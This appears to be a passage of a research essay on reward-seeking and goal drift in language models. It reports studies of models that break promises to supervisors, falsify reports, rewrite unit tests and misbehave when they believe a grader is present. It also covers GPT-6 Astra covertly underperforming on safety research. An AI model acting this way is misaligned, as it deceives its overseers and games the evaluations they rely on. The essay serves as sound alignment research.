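In *ThinkSwitch*, Saini and Pandey (2026) tried this with two versions of a small model, one that reasons and one that answers directly. They had the reasoning version answer 15 mathematics problems, deleted its reasoning traces, and trained the direct version on the questions and answers alone. They then blended the two versions' weights to update the reasoning version, and repeated the cycle. On 30 new competition problems, the direct version's score rose from 10 to 20 and the reasoning version's from 14 to 22. When they left the traces in the training data, both versions got worse.

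The direct model learns to match P(y | x) without generating z. It trains on the questions and answers, but not on the thoughts that connect them. The networks that copied AlphaZero's moves learned in the same way, except that the omitted step was a tree search instead of a written trace.

With only 15 training problems, the gain probably came more from bringing out abilities the model already had than from teaching it new mathematics. Some reasoning may also have survived outside the deleted traces, because a model that skips the separate reasoning block can still write a step-by-step solution in its answer (*HyperThink*, 2026). A higher score in direct mode therefore doesn't show that all the computation has moved into a single pass.

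Reinforcement learning can also compress reasoning without a separate teacher. In the letter-replacement experiment, the model learned to turn "bae" into "a" without writing down an intermediate step, which it now computed using its weights. It still wrote out a solution, but each written step covered more of the computation.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* proposes making this a regular cycle. Developers would find recurring questions that a deployed model uses many tokens to answer, then add short, correct answers to the next model's training data. The next model would answer those questions quickly and save longer reasoning for unfamiliar ones.

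A cycle like this could replace an expected-score calculation at the doors with an immediate answer of "right". Producing that answer, like looking up a Q-learner's stored value, would include no step that could take new odds into account.

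## Whether extended reasoning separates a model's goals from its beliefs

A model that writes out its reasoning can at least take new odds into account before it answers, but its goals may also change along the way. Suppose a model recommends the right-hand door after a short trace and the left-hand door after a long one. An ideal planner's utilities stay fixed however long it searches, so the extra reasoning could only have changed its estimates. In a language model, the extra text might instead have lowered the value it assigns to water.

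Either change could produce the same recommendation. Adding a third door with a known 0.6 probability of water would distinguish them, as it did for the planners. A model that still valued water as much as before would choose the third door, while one that valued water less would still choose the left door.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They warn that a gradual shift may cause only subtle changes in behaviour. An agent can also deviate because it has formed a false belief about how to reach its objective, so a deviation alone doesn't show that its values have changed.

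### What a trace might be doing

A reasoning trace could state a goal that determines the model's choice. The model would write down the value it assigns to water and food, calculate, and act on the result. If a researcher lowers the probability of water to 0.3, the model should switch to the left door but still take the third door when that becomes available. Changing the stated goal should also change its choice. The model's weights would still contain the disposition to follow whatever goal the trace states, but someone could edit the goal itself as text without changing the facts.

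Alternatively, the trace could raise considerations while the weights supply a ready-made reaction to each. On reading that the water is unreliable, the model would avoid the right-hand door because unreliable options usually did badly in training. It would often choose well, especially if training had varied that fact. After an unfamiliar change, it might adjust by the wrong amount or in the wrong place, for instance by also avoiding the third door because it has water behind it. Beliefs and values would remain fused, and longer reasoning would only apply more of these fused evaluations.

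The trace could also be a rationalization of a choice the model had already made. In that case, the model would still go right when given the new odds, and only the text would change, perhaps to add that thirst is more urgent than hunger.

Telling a model about new odds in a prompt is a weak test of these accounts. A network trained with a sign showing the odds can respond correctly to the sign without separating its goals from its beliefs, and language models have trained on a lot of text about odds. A more informative test would change a belief in a way that training can't have prepared the model for, much as devaluation experiments changed what a food was worth to a rat without letting it practise at the lever.

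### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave models unfamiliar beliefs about their *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model and one that serves the developers behave identically. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's possible goals led to the same behaviour while the coin stayed at the end of the level.

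Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might not believe the statement or might realize it is being tested. In one transcript, a model sides with users against the grader, reasoning that graders will reward it for this.

The researchers therefore used *synthetic document finetuning*. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and transcripts set in a world where some claim is true, and the researchers then train the model under study to predict that text. They used about 4,600 documents for each imagined world. The documents describe what graders or people prefer, but never show an AI model acting on those preferences, because the model under study could simply imitate that behavior.

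Changing one belief at a time gave confusing results. A model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model that wants to serve users may assume that they like whatever the grader likes. The team therefore taught each model two opposed preferences. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users prefer loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

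gap = logit R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − logit R(users want comprehensions, grader wants loops),

where logit p = log[ p / (1 − p) ]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Using log-odds keeps different habits comparable, since a style that a model already uses 98 per cent of the time has little room to rise in percentage points.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the method could identify whom each was trained to please. It was right for all three on short Python problems. On the other three sets of tasks, it was wrong only for the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think their training hadn't fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

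### What the o3 checkpoints did

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions per pair. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during the run whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between those other three changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become better at acting on whatever they had read.

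The team also tested honesty, which matters more than the choice of quotation marks or loops. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and can then finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9 per cent of the time after learning the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one. The same contrast appeared in a task that puts the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

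These results show that the late checkpoint's choice was not fixed in advance. When the model's belief changed, its behaviour moved in the direction that a goal of pleasing the grader would imply, even though it had no chance to practise. The coding-style results are also hard to explain as ready-made reactions, since ordinary training is unlikely to have taught the model to use loops whenever a grader is said to dislike comprehensions. The honesty results are less decisive on this point because the documents described situations similar to the test.

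However, beliefs and values didn't separate completely. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint keep its promise much more often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient to the model. Such text should change a planner's choices only by changing its predictions. If they're right, an edit aimed at one belief also changed how much weight the model gave to one of its values.

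A belief can also affect a trace only if the model recalls it. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader prefers single quotes, forgets that the leadership prefers double quotes, and uses single quotes. That choice is little evidence of which party the model would favour if it recalled both preferences. In another transcript, it recalls the leadership's rule against deception, works out how a grader would score the task, and breaks its promise anyway. This looks much more like a stated goal governing a choice, though the researchers chose both transcripts as illustrations.

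The experiment was designed to vary how much reinforcement learning a checkpoint had received, not how long it reasoned. Later checkpoints might reason for longer and so have more chances to recall the documents, but Højmark and colleagues conclude that neither this nor several other alternatives adequately explains the trend. One could test whether reasoning connects the belief to the choice by making the same copies answer with an empty trace. If the 78-point gap between 87 and 9 per cent shrank to a few points, the connection would depend on the trace, whereas an unchanged gap would mean it was already in the weights.

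### A stronger goal or a stronger belief?

The growing gap could mean that training made o3 care more about its grader, or that it made o3 more inclined to believe a grader was present. Let q be the model's probability that something is grading it, and w the weight it gives to the grader's approval. The pull towards the grader's preference is q × w. A rise from 2 to 9 could come from q rising from 0.2 to 0.9 while w stays at 10, or from w rising from 10 to 45 while q stays at 0.2. The same ambiguity arose with agents A and B, which stored only the product of a probability and a score.

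Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic that shows how much can depend on q. The researchers trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find, and it cheated readily on graded tasks. When no grader was visible, it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or benchmarks, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the prompt said it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible, the researchers could get it to do the things it had refused.

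Hacker Opus might have one goal, a good grade, and pursue it only when it believes that grades are available. Or it might have two sets of habits and switch between them when it notices a grader, like a goal-conditioned network that stores separate reflexes for each destination. Changing the grader's preferences would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model's goal is a good grade, it should follow the new preferences, whereas a fixed set of cheating habits should continue as before.

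Højmark and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two other models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by rewriting the unit tests. Their documents described only which coding styles the grader and its rivals preferred, without mentioning unit tests or cheating. On short Python problems, the original version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader's preference between loops and comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. At least in gpt-oss-120b, learning to cheat seems to have strengthened a general tendency that new beliefs can redirect.

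In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo may have had less reason to learn about graders, or it may not have absorbed the documents' content. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their procedure extensively before it worked reliably, so they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

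If a model stores its belief about the grader separately from its goal of pleasing the grader, ordinary safety training becomes less reliable. Suppose developers penalize the late checkpoint whenever it breaks a promise. It could respond by valuing honesty more, or by learning that graders in such tasks check for broken promises. Either change would improve its behaviour during training equally, but the second would give it no reason to keep a promise when it believed nobody was checking.

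### The same code with a different purpose

In November 2026 OpenAI published a comparison of its models' performance on coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. As quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the main result was that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks appeared to be safety research, and about 16 per cent when they appeared to be research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the paired tasks used technically identical code, and the researchers changed only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation.

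The technical work was the same, so Astra's lower score on safety research can't reflect a lack of skill. But the gap alone doesn't show that beliefs and values are fused. A task's purpose is a fact about the world, and an agent whose values are fully separate from its beliefs might learn that purpose, object to it and work less hard.

The traces are more informative, because they show that most of the lost work came from runs in which Astra voiced some unease but never wrote down a decision to do less. When OpenAI excluded outright refusals, the gap fell only from 6 percentage points to 5, and when it also excluded traces with an explicit decision to withhold help, the gap was still 4.7 points. It fell to 0.75 points only after OpenAI removed every remaining trace with even a brief ethical doubt. If a stated goal had governed the choice, one would expect Astra to have written that it objected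 to the work and had decided to do less of it.

This fits a learned reaction to worrying material better than a goal that Astra stated and then followed. The evidence is still correlational, since excluding the traces that express doubt also excludes the tasks most likely to raise doubts, and those tasks may differ in other ways. Researchers could test whether the connection is causal by deleting the expressions of doubt partway through a run and letting the model continue.

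A model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of its goals because training can reward a good answer without checking that the reasoning mentions everything that influenced it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the activations of its model Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

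### Longer reasoning and inconsistent answers

If longer reasoning made a model follow a stable goal, its answers to the same question should become more consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency by sampling at least 30 answers to most questions and dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if all of its error comes from scatter.

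Suppose the third of three doors is correct, and models A and B each pick it 40 per cent of the time. When model A is wrong, it always picks the first door, while model B divides its mistakes equally between the first and second doors. If we write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen door and 0s for the others, and measure error by squared distance, both models have an error of 1.2. The variance is 0.48 for model A and 0.66 for model B. Dividing variance by error gives an error-incoherence of 0.40 for A and 0.55 for B. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic measure of error, but they report that the squared version leads to similar conclusions.

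The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Models were more incoherent on questions that they reasoned about for longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared different runs on the *same* question. On science questions, runs with longer traces than the median had clearly higher error-incoherence than runs with shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same. On a programming task, runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

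Longer reasoning may accompany inconsistency without causing it, since a model may think longer on a given run because it has started badly or noticed a contradiction. When the researchers raised the limit on models' reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is better evidence of what extra reasoning does, because the researchers chose the amount. They suggest that a higher limit gives a model more room to backtrack and correct its errors. Averaging several answers also helped, with variance falling in inverse proportion to the number averaged.

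Some of the safety questions are about what a model would want for itself, so they are closer to stated preferences. When asked one about its own disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer on nearly every run. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options and let models reply freely, the replies varied more in meaning on questions that prompted longer reasoning. They measured this by converting each reply, without its reasoning trace, into a list of numbers and calculating how widely the replies were scattered. Bias can't be measured here because these questions have no correct answer, and a comparison between questions can't show whether thinking longer about one of them would have changed a model's preference or made it more stable.

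Even a precise measure of how much a model's choices vary doesn't show whether its goals or its beliefs are changing. Suppose a planner always scores water at 10 but estimates the odds as 0.5 on half its runs and 0.3 on the others, so it goes right half the time and left half the time. An agent whose estimate of the odds stays fixed, but whose score for water alternates between 10 and 6, behaves the same way. Both have the same error-incoherence, though only the second has unstable values. Consistent choices don't prove that goals and beliefs are separate either, since a Q-learner with a finished table chooses the same door every time.

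Hägele and colleagues ran an experiment that separates learning an objective from being able to pursue it. They trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Because the surface was known, they could measure how far each network's average path ended from the true minimum (bias) and how much its paths scattered (variance). Both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster, which means that the networks' grasp of the objective improved faster than their ability to pursue it consistently. Error-incoherence also rose as a path got longer, since each step started from wherever the previous one had ended.

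A long trace can accumulate errors in the same way, and a model that has strayed from its task after 10,000 words may look as if it has adopted a new goal. The usual remedy is to compare one's position with the target and correct the difference. A model could do this by restating its original goal in the trace and checking its progress against it, provided that the written goal affects what the model does next.

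Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of capable models on hard tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly specified training objectives, which would add bias that greater capability doesn't remove. The promise-breaking checkpoint may be an example. When a test's grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model's errors can be as scattered as any other model's. Its consistent preference for satisfying the grader shows up only when the grader rewards something the developers don't want.

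### Why varied training may favour general strategies

A preference for the grader might arise because it is useful in many tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It quantifies the training pressures responsible, so that researchers can test claims that have so far rested mostly on qualitative argument. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine when training favours reward-seeking in particular, and offers the hypothesis that more diverse training makes it more likely to emerge.

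Training on more varied environments slows a model's learning of specialized skills without slowing its learning of a general habit of working out what the grader checks for. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes. If they are split evenly among 10 environments, the model gets 1,000 chances to learn the skill each one requires, compared with only 10 if they are split among 1,000 environments. The general habit can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes either way.

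In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning that starts out less probable can still dominate by the end of training if diversity is sufficiently increased. The boundary between the outcomes is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so offsetting each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying diversity by about a constant factor.

Several strategies besides seeking reward work everywhere, including arithmetic, careful reading and, as long as the graders reward it, trying to do what the user wants. A variety of environments therefore doesn't by itself favor a model that serves the grader over one that serves the user. That advantage arises only in environments where serving the grader conflicts with serving the user, such as a coding task that a model can pass by rewriting the tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations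 close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible. For example, a model might want approval for its own sake, or only because approval protects it from further modification. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between these motivations. One could try to distinguish them by teaching a model that its grader can no longer affect it, which should matter only to a model that wanted approval as protection.

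A general strategy of pleasing graders requires some separation of beliefs from values. Graders in different environments reward different things, so a model that follows the strategy has to work out what the current grader rewards and then use its skills to produce it. Varied training therefore encourages the model to represent the grader's preferences separately from its own abilities, just as training on many goals favours a reusable world model over a table for each goal. The o3 results suggest that a model's belief about what the grader rewards can change while its tendency to try to please the grader remains.

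If every environment rewards the grader's approval, training never varies how much approval is worth, just as the Sokoban network's training never varied the penalty for a step. That network developed a preference for short paths, but no single number represented it. Similarly, a language model could consistently seek its grader's approval without having any component that an engineer could weaken to reduce that tendency.

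Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment that comes close to testing for such a component. Pushing Claude Fable 5's activations away from a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model therefore uses that representation, but the edit could have weakened either its belief that a grader was present or its goal of pleasing one. Researchers could distinguish these by asking the edited model whether anything is grading it and what the grader rewards. If it still answered correctly but no longer acted on the answer, the edit would have changed a value but not the belief.
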